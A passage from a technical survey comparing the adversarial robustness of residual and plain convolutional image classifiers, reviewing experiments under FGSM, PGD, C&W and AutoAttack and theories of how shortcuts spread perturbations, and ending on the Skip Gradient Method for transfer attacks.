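A network with low accuracy is not necessarily robust. MobileNet-0.50, a small network for phones, has an accuracy of only 59.1% and was among the most vulnerable of the 18 networks. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, the deeper networks were generally more accurate and also tolerated slightly larger perturbations under the ℓ∞ measure. The formula describes the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness that these networks achieved, and a network can do worse on both.

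Su and colleagues also conclude that architecture family matters more than size. Their main evidence is that networks in the same family behaved alike even when their sizes differed. The three ResNets, for example, range from 25.7 to 60.6 million parameters. They also cite AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters and was the most robust, and MobileNet-0.50, which has about 1.5 million and was vulnerable. This example is less convincing because one would expect the same result if size did help. NASNet is a better example, since it has about 50% more parameters than AlexNet but tolerates only far smaller perturbations.

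### The share of images that an attack fools

The ranking can reverse when the attack budget is fixed and robustness is measured by how many images change label. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) attacked VGG-16, ResNet-50 and several transformers on 1,000 ImageNet images that all the networks classified correctly. VGG-16 had the highest attack success rate under FGSM and PGD, whether the budget limited the largest change to a pixel value, the Euclidean length of the perturbation or the sum of all the changes. Under C&W, success rates were similar for all the networks except one large transformer.

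They suggest that VGG-16's lower accuracy is one reason, because less accurate features may also be less robust. Su and colleagues found the opposite on their frontier, where less accurate networks were more robust. The choice of images may explain part of this difference. ResNet-50 classifies 79.0% of clean images correctly and VGG-16 71.6%. Testing only on images that both get right excludes many that only ResNet-50 gets right, and ResNet-50 is probably easiest to fool on those. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the trend that Su and colleagues found also held on the 327 images that all 18 of the 2018 classifiers labelled correctly.

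The PGD attack used by Aldahdooh and colleagues was also fairly weak. It took ten steps of ε/10 each, which left about as little room to reverse a step as the attack in the 2017 segmentation study, where the residual backbone was also more robust.

*Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (Folz, Palacio and colleagues, 2018) also found VGG-16 easier to fool than ResNet-50, though with transferred attacks rather than white-box ones. The researchers computed FGSM perturbations on each of four ImageNet classifiers and tested them on the other three. VGG-16 lost accuracy fastest, followed by ResNet-50, AlexNet and Inception v3.

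This design puts VGG-16 at a disadvantage. Both networks faced perturbations from AlexNet and Inception v3, but VGG-16 also faced those from ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 faced those from VGG-16. Folz and colleagues found that perturbations from ResNet-50 were the most effective on other networks, so of the two, only VGG-16 faced the most damaging set. In their white-box tests, which did not include VGG-16, an undefended ResNet-50 resisted FGSM moderately well but failed completely under ten-step FGSM and C&W.

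### Why accuracy can help by one measure and hurt by another

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) used reinforcement learning to generate tens of thousands of network architectures for CIFAR-10 and compared them. A network's accuracy under attack correlated strongly with its accuracy on clean images and only weakly with its size. If this pattern held for VGG and ResNet, ResNet would probably be the more robust of the two.

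Some of this correlation comes from measuring robustness as accuracy under attack. A network that misclassifies an image before the attack will usually misclassify it afterwards, so clean accuracy sets a rough ceiling on accuracy under attack. If a network starts classifying some harder images correctly, its accuracy under a weak attack can rise even if it tolerates no larger perturbations on the images it already classified correctly. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding the images that were misclassified before the attack.

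The choice of target matters as well, and a calculation by Cubuk and colleagues shows why. Let Δ be the difference between the network's highest class score and its second highest, and let r be the rate at which the attack closes that gap as the perturbation grows. For small perturbations,

smallest ε ≈ Δ / r.

A network can therefore be robust because its scores are far apart (large Δ) or because they respond slowly to changes in the input (small r). Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales Δ and r equally, so the smallest perturbation, ε, stays the same. This makes ε a fairer basis for comparing architectures than any test that depends on the scale of the scores.

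The C&W attack can require the target label's score to exceed the others by a fixed amount, κ. In the 2018 experiments, the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50 with κ = 40, yet other measures put that network among the most vulnerable. Su and colleagues explain that the range of scores differs between networks, so the same κ is harder to reach on some than on others.

A successful untargeted attack nearly always closes the gap between the network's top two scores first. Cubuk and colleagues report this for more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 on the 0 to 255 scale. They also found that this gap is very small for many images, and that the proportion of such images varies little between networks. As a result, the number of errors an attack adds grows roughly in proportion to ε while ε is small. For ImageNet networks under FGSM, it grew as ε to a power between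 0.9 and 1.1.

Few images have a top score close to that of a distant class. When the one-step attack targeted the least likely label, the power relating errors to a small perturbation budget rose to between 1.8 and 2.2. Halving a small budget therefore roughly halves the errors under the untargeted attack but cuts them to about a quarter under the targeted one.

Su and colleagues derived their law from attacks with randomly chosen targets. A random choice among 999 wrong labels almost never picks the runner-up, so they measured how far a network is from confusing unrelated classes. Aldahdooh and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which measure how far a network is from its most likely mistake. VGG could therefore do better in one experiment and ResNet in the other without either experiment being wrong.

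Su and colleagues suggest that the trade-off they found arises because more accurate networks are more sensitive to fine distinctions. Telling one breed of dog from another raises accuracy on ImageNet, but a network that responds to such small differences may also respond to small perturbations. In the formula, r would rise with accuracy. This seems plausible, but they did not test it by changing a network's sensitivity while keeping its architecture fixed.

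### Random changes to handwritten digits

VGG also does better when the changes to the image are random. Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, trained five networks on MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits, and altered up to 200 randomly chosen pixels in each test image, about a quarter of the total. They changed pixels in four ways: turning white pixels black, turning black pixels white, inverting any pixel, and inverting pixels on the edge of the digit. The table gives the percentage of digits each network still recognised after 200 changes.

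| Network | White to black | Black to white | Any pixel | Edge pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 74.8 | 62.1 | 36.3 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 | 51.3 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 48.9 | 55.9 | 36.3 | 56.3 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 53.1 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 48.5 |
| Fully connected network | 40.6 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 60.9 |

VGG-19 also beat ResNet-50 after 10, 40 and 100 changes under every rule, although both recognised over 99% of the clean digits. Cheng and Hu conclude that networks without shortcuts appear to outperform residual networks of similar complexity.

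The paper's results give reasons to doubt that shortcuts were responsible. ResNet-50V2 also has shortcuts, but unlike ResNet-50 it applies batch normalisation and ReLU before each convolution. It did better than ResNet-50 under all four rules, by almost 17 percentage points on edge pixels, and matched VGG-19 when the pixels were chosen without regard to colour. The fully connected network has no shortcuts, yet it came last when white pixels turned black and was behind both ResNets when black pixels turned white. The networks also differ in complexity, since VGG-19 in its ImageNet form has more than five times as many parameters as a 50-layer ResNet.

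Training was also unusually short. Cheng and Hu cut the learning rate tenfold after every epoch (one pass through the training images), so most of the learning took place in the first few epochs. The number of epochs varied between networks because they stopped training each one, except the fully connected network, once it reached 99% validation accuracy.

Random changes are a poor substitute for an adversarial attack because they mostly cancel out. DeepFool, a gradient attack that typically altered at least 200 pixels, reduced the accuracy of a network similar to ResNet-50 to 13.0%. ResNet-50 itself was still between 30% and 51% accurate after 200 random changes. The experiment is good evidence that this VGG-19 tolerated corrupted digits better than this ResNet-50, but we can learn little from it about what an attacker with access to the weights could do.

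### Both kinds of network under AutoAttack

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports results for the same ImageNet networks under 40-step PGD and the stronger AutoAttack, which directly tests whether the ranking holds under a stronger attack. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 1,000 images for each attack and pixel values from 0 to 1. ResNet-50 (32×4d) is a variant also called ResNeXt-50, SE-ResNet-50 adds a simple form of attention, and ResNet-50 (swsl) had extra training on a much larger collection of images.

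| Network | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.001 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.003 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 24.9 | 14.3 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 (32×4d) | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 35.4 | 21.6 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50 (swsl) | 81.2 | 24.7 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

At ε = 0.001, ResNet-50 (32×4d) is 1.9 points ahead of VGG-16 under PGD and 3.5 points behind it under AutoAttack. Neither difference is conclusive with only 1,000 images, because chance could easily account for the first and the second is only about twice its standard error. But the PGD result alone would have suggested that the residual network was at least as robust, and the result under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, does not support that.

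PGD, the weaker attack, also overestimated the robustness of every residual network in the table more than that of VGG-16. AutoAttack removed 37% of the robust accuracy that VGG-16 had under PGD, compared with 53% for ResNet-50 (32×4d), 67% for ResNet-50 (swsl), 43% for ResNet-18 and 39% for SE-ResNet-50. Similarly, among the segmentation networks, ResNet-101 lost much of its lead when the attack used ten steps instead of one. Simple gradient attacks often seem to find a smaller share of the perturbations that exist for a residual network, although five networks are a small sample and differ in more than architecture.

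The clean scores of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are only 1.6 points apart, so comparing them helps check the role of accuracy. VGG-16 is slightly ahead under both attacks and at both budgets, so there is no sign of a residual advantage when accuracy is roughly equal. However, SE-ResNet-50 beats VGG-16 throughout, and the spread among the residual networks is wider than the gap between VGG-16 and any plain ResNet in the table.

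In another test, from *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), a ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 17.8% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.001, slightly above VGG-16's 16.7%. The two figures come from different sets of images and possibly different attack settings, so they don't show which network is more robust. They do suggest that the answer at this budget may depend on which ResNet-50 is tested.

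All of these differences occur at tiny budgets. On the 0 to 255 scale, ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of a brightness level, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. At ε = 0.003, still less than one level, no network in the table has accuracy above 0.6%. At ε = 0.005, or 1.3 levels, AutoAttack reduces all of them to 0.0%. The ResNet-50 in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* also had 0.0% accuracy at 4/255, a standard budget for ImageNet.

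Su and colleagues report much larger distortions, with a fitted 6.5 brightness levels for VGG-16 and 4.7 for ResNet-v2-152, because their attacks had to produce a specific, randomly chosen label. Getting VGG-16 to make any mistake takes a far smaller change. VGG's advantage in their experiment would matter for preventing one particular confusion, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, but it would not protect a classifier from an attacker who is content with any wrong answer.

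### Separating shortcuts from everything else

None of these comparisons removes the shortcuts from a ResNet and keeps the rest. Some of the remaining differences between VGG and ResNet could push the result either way, and batch normalisation, which the original VGG-16 lacks, is an obvious candidate. Once training is over, batch normalisation replaces each value a in a channel with

γ(a − μ)/σ + β,

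where μ and σ are the mean and spread that the channel had during training, and γ and β are learned. A perturbation of size d in that channel becomes γd/σ. Where σ is small compared with γ, the layer amplifies the perturbation.

The formula alone does not show whether batch normalisation makes a whole network more vulnerable, because training can compensate with smaller weights elsewhere. The gap between ResNet-50 and ResNet-50V2 on corrupted digits suggests that the position of the normalisation can matter, but moving it also changes what passes along the shortcut. A cleaner experiment would train VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation, keeping the training otherwise the same, and attack both versions with AutoAttack.

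Input size can distort a comparison too. An attacker has more pixel values to change when a network takes larger images, so the same ε can shift the network's scores further. The 2018 study tried to correct for this by dividing the Euclidean length of each perturbation by the number of pixels, but this overcorrects. If every one of n pixel values changes by d, the Euclidean length is d√n, and dividing by n gives d/√n, which still falls as the image grows. The resulting measure would be 25% lower for a network with inputs 299 pixels wide than for one with inputs 224 pixels wide, even if both required the same change to each pixel. The ℓ∞ results don't have this particular flaw.

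Training length may also confound the comparison. In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020), an ordinary feed-forward network became less robust as training continued after the training error had levelled off. Two published networks that reached their final accuracy at different speeds might therefore differ in robustness for that reason alone.

The same work compared networks with and without shortcuts, but it used "deep pursuit" networks, which revise the activations of all their layers over many iterations, rather than ordinary ResNets, which compute them in a single pass. Adding shortcuts made the deep pursuit networks more robust after fewer iterations. The proposed explanation is that without shortcuts, information needs more iterations to travel through the layers, a problem that doesn't arise in a single pass. *Sparsity Meets Robustness* (2020) found that removing the shortcuts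 from ResNet-20 lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but the networks it compared were adversarially trained.

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) provides data for a much larger set of controlled comparisons. It reports attacks on all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, which differ in one small module and are otherwise the same. The module has six connections, and each can be a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, an average over 3×3 pixels, a shortcut, or nothing. Every network had the same standard training for 200 epochs, which removes many of the differences that complicate the comparison between VGG and ResNet.

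Jung and colleagues found that architecture made a large difference, with mean robust accuracy ranging from 20% to 41% among networks with the same number of parameters. Their attacks included FGSM, 40-step PGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD, and Square Attack, and they found signs that different architectures are susceptible to different attacks. A ranking of architectures under one attack may therefore not hold under another, even with identical training.

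Because shortcuts are one of the five options, the collection contains pairs of networks in which one has a shortcut where the other has no connection. Neither option adds weights, so such a pair isolates the effect of the shortcut far better than VGG-16 and ResNet-101 do. The results would still apply only to small images and fairly small networks. For ImageNet, the natural pair to compare is the matched 34-layer networks of He and colleagues, which both use batch normalisation.

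## How shortcuts change the way a perturbation spreads

Most of the theories that might explain an advantage for residual networks were developed to explain training, and they describe how the gradient passes from a network's output back through its layers. An attacker computes the gradient all the way back to the input pixels, so the same mathematics also describes how a perturbation spreads. This mathematics gives mixed evidence on whether shortcuts help the defender or the attacker.

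### Amplification from layer to layer

A very small perturbation δ changes a network's outputs by about Jδ, where J is the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. By the chain rule, J is a product with one factor per layer. If Jₗ is the Jacobian of Fₗ, then

chained network: J = J_L ⋯ J₂ J₁

residual network: J = (I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁),

where each shortcut contributes an identity matrix I.

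The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and its norm is the largest of them. If every Jₗ has norm s, a chained network with L layers stretches a perturbation by at most s^L, and a residual network with L blocks by at most (1 + s)^L. With s = 0.9 and L = 10, these bounds are 0.35 and 613, so the residual network looks far more vulnerable.

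But these are upper bounds, which a network reaches only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Giving both networks the same s is also unrealistic. A chained layer has to carry the whole signal, while a residual branch only adds a correction to it, so a trained branch may have a much smaller norm. With s = 0.1, the residual bound is 2.6.

*Residual Alignment* (2024) reports measurements of this kind. In a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest singular value of a branch's Jacobian was close to one divided by the block's depth in the network. If that held exactly, the bound for L blocks would be

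(1 + 1)(1 + 1/2)(1 + 1/3) ⋯ (1 + 1/L) = L + 1,

or 11 for ten blocks. The bound would then grow in proportion to depth instead of exponentially.

But the same work reports that the most-stretched directions of different blocks lined up after training, though not at initialisation, when the weights are still random. The small stretches therefore compound, and the true amplification in those directions may be close to the bound.

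*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) presents similar results. In a single residual block, a large share of the singular values equalled 1, as expected if the shortcut passes most directions through unchanged, but a fair number were above 1. Over a whole stage, which contains several blocks, none equalled 1 and a few were very large, and an attacker needs only one direction with such a large value.

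Shortcuts also make it harder to remove a perturbation. A chained layer can map one to zero, but a residual block whose branch has norm s < 1 preserves at least a fraction 1 − s of the perturbation's size, whatever its direction. Ten blocks with s = 0.1 therefore preserve at least about 35% of it.

Robustness depends on the gap between the top two class scores as well as on the norm of J, so even an exact value for the norm would not show which network is more robust. A chained network that shrank every difference to a third would also bring images of different classes closer together, which would shrink the gap. It is more useful to compare how much a network stretches an adversarial perturbation with how much it stretches the difference between an image of a cat and an image of a dog.

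### A residual network as a collection of paths

Multiplying out the residual product for three blocks gives eight terms:

(I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂ + J₃J₂J₁.

Each term corresponds to one path through the network. At every block, a path takes either the shortcut or the branch, so L blocks give 2^L paths. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves in general that the gradient reaching any layer of a residual network is a sum over all paths from the output to that layer. Each path contributes the product of the Jacobians along it.

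Which paths contribute most to the bound depends on the size of the branches. In the ten-block example with s = 0.9, paths through exactly five branches contribute the most, 149 out of 613. With s = 0.1, paths through at most one branch contribute 2.0 out of 2.6.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) used this expansion in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* to explain why very deep residual networks can be trained. An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are averaged, and its accuracy falls only gradually as members are removed. To test whether a residual network behaves this way, Veit et al. deleted parts of networks trained on CIFAR-10 without retraining them.

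Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting the branch of one block from a 110-layer ResNet made almost no difference, except at the blocks that reduce resolution, where it had a modest effect. This ResNet has 54 blocks and therefore 2⁵⁴ paths. Removing ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of those paths, about one in a thousand, but the error was still only about 20%. Shuffling the order of the blocks also raised the error smoothly.

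The typical path goes through 27 of the 54 branches, but almost all of the gradient that reached the input came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Longer paths contributed little because the gradient along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of branches. A new network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch had an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% with ordinary training, which suggests that the long paths are unnecessary.

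*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) further supports this view. A 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% for a 110-layer ResNet with the same number of parameters.

### Can the paths average out an attack?

Averaging can make a real ensemble more robust. Suppose M separately trained networks average their scores, and the gradient at each pixel has a typical size m in every network. If the gradients are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the averaged gradient has a typical size of m/√M. With a hundred networks, an attacker could change the scores only a tenth as much with a small perturbation of the same size, while the gap between the class scores would stay about the same.

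This depends on the gradients being unrelated. If the gradients of any two networks have correlation ρ, the typical size of the average is

m · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

With ρ = 0.5, a hundred networks reduce it only to 0.71m, and adding more hardly helps.

The paths of a residual network are far from independent. All 2⁵⁴ paths in the 110-layer network are drawn from the same 54 branches, and two paths chosen at random share about half of theirs. A perturbation that exploits a weakness in one branch affects the half of all paths that pass through it. The alignment between blocks in trained networks also suggests that contributions from different branches tend to add up instead of cancelling.

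One backward pass computes the gradient summed over all paths, so a white-box attacker does not have to deal with them one by one. Veit and colleagues say that residual networks are not strict ensembles, and they did not test adversarial perturbations. A perturbation of the image enters every path at once, whereas deleting a block damages only half of them.

At most, the dominance of short paths suggests that a very deep ResNet behaves like a much shallower one, because a perturbation that passes through fewer branches has fewer chances to grow. That would not give the ResNet an advantage over a network that is already shallow, such as VGG-16, which has only 16 layers. In that ResNet, 5 to 17 blocks amount to 10 to 34 layers.

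### Gradients that stay correlated

Other work studies how the gradient changes from one input to another. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) first took untrained networks that map one number to another and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. The gradient changed gradually with the input in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers and no shortcuts it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next, an effect they call shattering.

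The cause is the ReLU, which switches neurons on and off. They assume that half of the neurons in each layer are active for any given input and that a quarter are active for both inputs in a typical pair. For each input, the gradient is a sum over all the paths made up of active neurons. Half of the neurons active for the first input are also active for the second, so each additional layer halves the share of paths that the two gradients have in common. After L layers, the correlation between them is

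(1/2)^L.

In a residual block without batch normalisation, the shortcut passes on the whole of the gradient, while the branch adds a part that only half agrees between the two inputs. The variance of the gradient doubles (1 + 1), while the covariance grows by a factor of 3/2 (1 + 1/2). The correlation is therefore

(3/4)^L.

At ten layers, this gives 0.056 for the residual network and 0.001 for the chained one. Both still fall exponentially.

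Batch normalisation has a much larger effect when combined with shortcuts. The signal in a residual network grows as each block adds to it, so normalisation scales down the later branches relative to the shortcut. The correlation then falls only as 1/(β√L), where β is a constant that multiplies every branch. For 100 layers, the model of Balduzzi and colleagues predicts a correlation of 0.7 when β = 0.1, but 0.1 when β = 1. In a chained network of the same depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks of up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 images.

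Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, studied random networks in the limit of very wide layers, where simple recurrences describe the average behaviour. In chained networks that use the S-shaped tanh function instead of ReLU, the angle between the internal representations of two inputs approaches a fixed value exponentially fast with depth, and gradients usually vanish or explode exponentially. Shortcuts slow the angle's convergence from exponential to polynomial and prevent gradients from vanishing.

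Shortcuts do not always prevent gradients from exploding. In the full residual design with ReLU, the gradient with respect to the activations still grows exponentially with depth, although the gradients with respect to the weights stay about the same size in every layer. The weight gradients matter more for training, but the exponential growth helps an attacker, who uses the gradient with respect to the input.

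Yang and Schoenholz also found that the best starting weights for a ReLU residual network on MNIST were those that pushed the representations of two inputs as far apart as possible without causing numerical problems. That helps a network tell digits apart, but it may also push a digit and its perturbed copy apart. They caution that their networks have neither convolutions nor batch normalisation, so the results may not carry over to the ResNets used in practice.

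### Why this does not explain the one-step results

In the segmentation study, ResNet-101's advantage was largest under one-step attacks, and its gradient apparently changed faster than VGG-16's. This is surprising if shortcuts keep gradients correlated, because that should help a one-step attacker, who relies on the gradient changing little over the step.

The conflict may arise partly because the theory's correlations are for pairs of unrelated inputs, whereas an adversarial perturbation moves an image only slightly and switches few neurons. If 99% of the neurons active for the original image in each layer stay active for the perturbed one, the same counting argument gives a correlation of 0.99^L between the two gradients in a chained network with L ReLU layers. The correlation is 0.86 for 15 ReLU layers, as in VGG-16, and 0.37 for 100.

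Shortcuts would raise the figure for the deeper network, but not necessarily above 0.86. The theory predicts steadier gradients for a residual network than for a chained network of the same depth, but it makes no prediction about a 101-layer residual network compared with a 16-layer chained one.

Batch normalisation may also matter. Balduzzi and colleagues found that, in deep chained networks without it, most neurons were either active for every input or active for none. A neuron that is always active behaves as a linear function, and one that is never active contributes nothing, so such a network is closer to linear than its depth suggests. With batch normalisation, most neurons were active for about half of the inputs. ResNet-101 has batch normalisation and VGG-16 does not, so VGG-16's gradient could be steadier, which would make FGSM more effective against it. If so, the one-step results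 would have little to do with shortcuts.

All these calculations are for networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It would take little compute to measure the correlation in trained networks, including VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation, by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at its perturbed copy.

Balduzzi and colleagues also found a way to prevent shattering without shortcuts. They replaced each ReLU with a pair and set the starting weights so that the whole network was initially linear. Chained networks of nearly 200 layers then trained about as well as residual ones. These networks could also help test the robustness claim. If they were as robust as residual networks of the same depth, that would suggest that any advantage comes from how a network trains rather than from having shortcuts during an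 attack.

### Blocks as steps of a differential equation

A residual block looks like one step of a numerical method for solving differential equations. With an explicit step size h, the block computes

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + h·Fₗ(xₗ),

which is Euler's method for the equation dx/dt = F(x, t). The image is the starting point, and each block moves it a short way along the solution. An ordinary ResNet has h = 1.

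Some differential equations are stable, meaning that solutions that start close together stay close together. If a network followed a stable equation, a small perturbation of the image would remain small. A numerical method preserves this property only if its steps are short enough. For example, when F(x) = −3x in one dimension, the gap between two exact solutions shrinks over time, but each Euler step of length h multiplies the gap by 1 − 3h. With h = 0.5 the gap halves in size at every step, but with h = 1 it doubles.

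This suggests reducing the step size as a defence. A smaller step size also lowers the worst-case bound to (1 + hs)^L. With s = 0.9, ten blocks and h = 0.1, the bound is 2.4 instead of 613.

This argument assumes that s stays the same, but it need not. Doubling the last set of weights in a ReLU branch doubles its output, so training can cancel a smaller h by learning larger weights. *Transforming Rank* (2026) similarly notes that untrained networks compute exactly the same function when larger starting weights offset a smaller branch scale in the right proportion. A small step size therefore guarantees nothing unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, keeps the branches from growing. Short steps also don't help if the underlying equation is unstable, and the singular values above 1 in trained residual blocks suggest that standard training does not produce a stable equation.

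Defences based on differential equations may also mask gradients. Some replace the fixed blocks with a numerical solver whose step sizes vary with each image. The attacker must then either backpropagate through a long computation whose structure depends on the input or solve a second equation backwards, which adds numerical errors. If PGD fails against such a network, the reason may be that the equation is stable or only that the gradient is poor. Square Attack, or perturbations transferred from an ordinary ResNet, would help distinguish these explanations.

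### Layers as approximate sparse coding

*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* takes a different approach, in which each layer tries to describe its input with as few features as possible. This is called sparse coding. Given an input x and a matrix B whose columns are the available features, it looks for non-negative weights w that minimise

½‖x − Bw‖² + λ·(sum of the weights).

The first term measures how badly the features reconstruct the input, and the second penalises using many of them. An ordinary network layer with a negative bias, w = ReLU(Bᵀx − λ), approximates the solution with little computation. A chained network therefore computes a series of rough solutions, and each layer can amplify the errors of the one before.

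The theory links sensitivity to mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two features. When two features are nearly the same, a small change in the input can switch the description from one to the other. The layers of a network can be combined into one large matrix, in which each shortcut adds a block that links distant layers. These blocks lower the minimum coherence the architecture allows.

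A lower minimum coherence does not mean that training gets closer to that minimum. In the iterative deep pursuit networks, the measured coherence was lower with shortcuts, but this may not hold for ordinary networks.

The paper also compares small, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with and without shortcuts. Each pair has the same depth, width and number of learned parameters, so this comparison is closer to the ideal than VGG-16 against ResNet-101. All the networks use batch normalisation. With four filters in the first group of layers, the residual networks were consistently more robust to FGSM than the chained ones. With eight filters, the chained networks were more robust at two of the depths tested.

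The proposed explanation is that these two residual networks reached zero training loss very quickly, so their weights stopped changing during the phase in which robustness usually improves most. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's training curves, in which only the iterative networks improved during this phase. The deeper chained networks were also hard to train, so some of the advantage of shortcuts may arise because the networks without them had learned less.

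The main limitation is that FGSM, which takes a single step, was the only attack tested. The segmentation results show that a residual network's robustness advantage after one step can shrink considerably after ten.

### Random noise inside the network

Some of the clearest evidence for residual networks concerns random noise. Analogue chips use less energy than digital ones but make small random errors in every calculation. In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) simulated these errors by adding Gaussian noise after every layer of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. They measured robustness by the midpoint noise level, the amount of noise at which accuracy falls halfway from its maximum to chance. Noisy training means training with the same noise that the network faces in use.

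| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Layers with added noise | Midpoint, standard training | Midpoint, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (chained) | 75 | 12 | 0.286 | 2.59 |
| VGG-11 (chained) | 87.7 | 27 | 0.154 | 2.957 |
| ResNet-18 (residual) | 87.0 | 33 | 0.495 | 3.023 |

With standard training, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had almost the same accuracy, but ResNet-18 tolerated more than three times as much noise, even though it had more layers with noise. Wang and colleagues say shortcuts are the likely reason. The branch of a block adds noise at three points, but the shortcut adds it at one point or none, so part of the signal gets through with little damage.

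This is a plausible mechanism, but the networks also differ in other ways, including dropout and learning rate. The noise measure also depends on the scale of the activations. If one ReLU layer's weights double and the next layer's halve, the network computes the same function, but noise of a fixed size added between them has half the effect. Since the signal in a residual network tends to grow as blocks add to it, ResNet-18 may simply have had larger activations. After noisy training, its lead over VGG-11 was only about 2%.

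The mechanism also does not apply to adversarial perturbations, because the image is already perturbed when it reaches the first shortcut. A shortcut can carry a clean signal past a noisy branch, but here it carries the perturbation along with the signal.

A random perturbation has a small component in every direction, so the Jacobian typically stretches it by the root mean square of the singular values. An adversarial perturbation can concentrate on the direction with the largest singular value. For example, a Jacobian with 990 singular values equal to 1 and ten equal to 20 stretches a random perturbation by a factor of about 2.2 and the worst one by a factor of 20. The few very large singular values measured across stages of trained residual networks suggest a similar pattern. A network with this pattern could tolerate random noise well and still be easy to attack.

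Residual networks also don't always do better with random changes. VGG-19 outperformed ResNet-50 on altered digits, where the noise was in the image, so the shortcuts had no clean signal to preserve.

### Theory since 2025

Recent theory explains more precisely how shortcuts affect training, but it explains little about robustness. *Transforming Rank* explains how a chained network loses effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a signal can still vary after many layers. Shortcuts preserve effective rank because the identity matrix has full rank. This keeps more information available for learning, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who needs only one direction that changes the answer.

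*Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) analyses how shortcuts, depth, parameter count and batch size affect how easily training reduces the loss. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) says that earlier work on shortcuts explains how well deep networks train and how their matrices behave.

That paper's own result is more directly relevant to robustness, although it covers only two-layer networks with a single number as input. In this setting, a shortcut that adds a freely chosen linear function of the input prevents training from settling at a point that is worse than the best, but it does not change which functions are the best solutions. A network without the shortcut would therefore have no disadvantage in robustness if it reached a best solution. If something similar held for deep networks, any difference in robustness would depend on which solutions training finds,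 and it could change with the length of training, the starting weights or the training data.

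## Shortcuts and attacks that transfer between networks

A transfer attack uses perturbations computed on a source network to fool a target network. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Skip Connections Matter* that perturbations from residual networks transfer better if the attacker gives the shortcuts more weight than they have in the true gradient. Shortcuts in one network may therefore make other networks easier to attack, including networks without shortcuts.

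### Favouring the shortcut in the backward pass

Take two residual blocks whose branches have Jacobians J₁ and J₂, and let g be the gradient of the loss at the output of the second block, written as a row vector. The gradient at the input of the first block is g(I + J₂)(I + J₁), which is again a sum over paths. The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) multiplies the branch part by a factor γ below 1 at every block:

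g(I + γJ₂)(I + γJ₁) = g + γgJ₂ + γgJ₁ + γ²gJ₂J₁.

With γ = 0.5, the term that passes through one branch counts half as much, and the term that passes through both counts a quarter as much. In a deeper network, the method multiplies the term for a path through k branches by γᵏ, so short paths dominate the gradient even more. The forward pass stays the same, and the method adds no computation.

SGM would not change these attacks on a chained network. Such a network has only one path, so SGM would multiply the whole gradient by a positive constant, and these attacks use only the gradient's sign.

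The idea came from a small experiment in which Wu and colleagues used ResNet-18 to compute iterated FGSM perturbations for 5,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested them on VGG-19. At each of ResNet-18's last three blocks, they sent the gradient through either the shortcut or the branch. Skipping the branches of the last two blocks raised the success rate from 52.5% to 62.1%, while going through all three branches gave the worst result. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) later extended this work in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*. They note that success falls if the gradient uses only shortcuts, because it then carries too little information about the input.

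### How well the perturbations transfer

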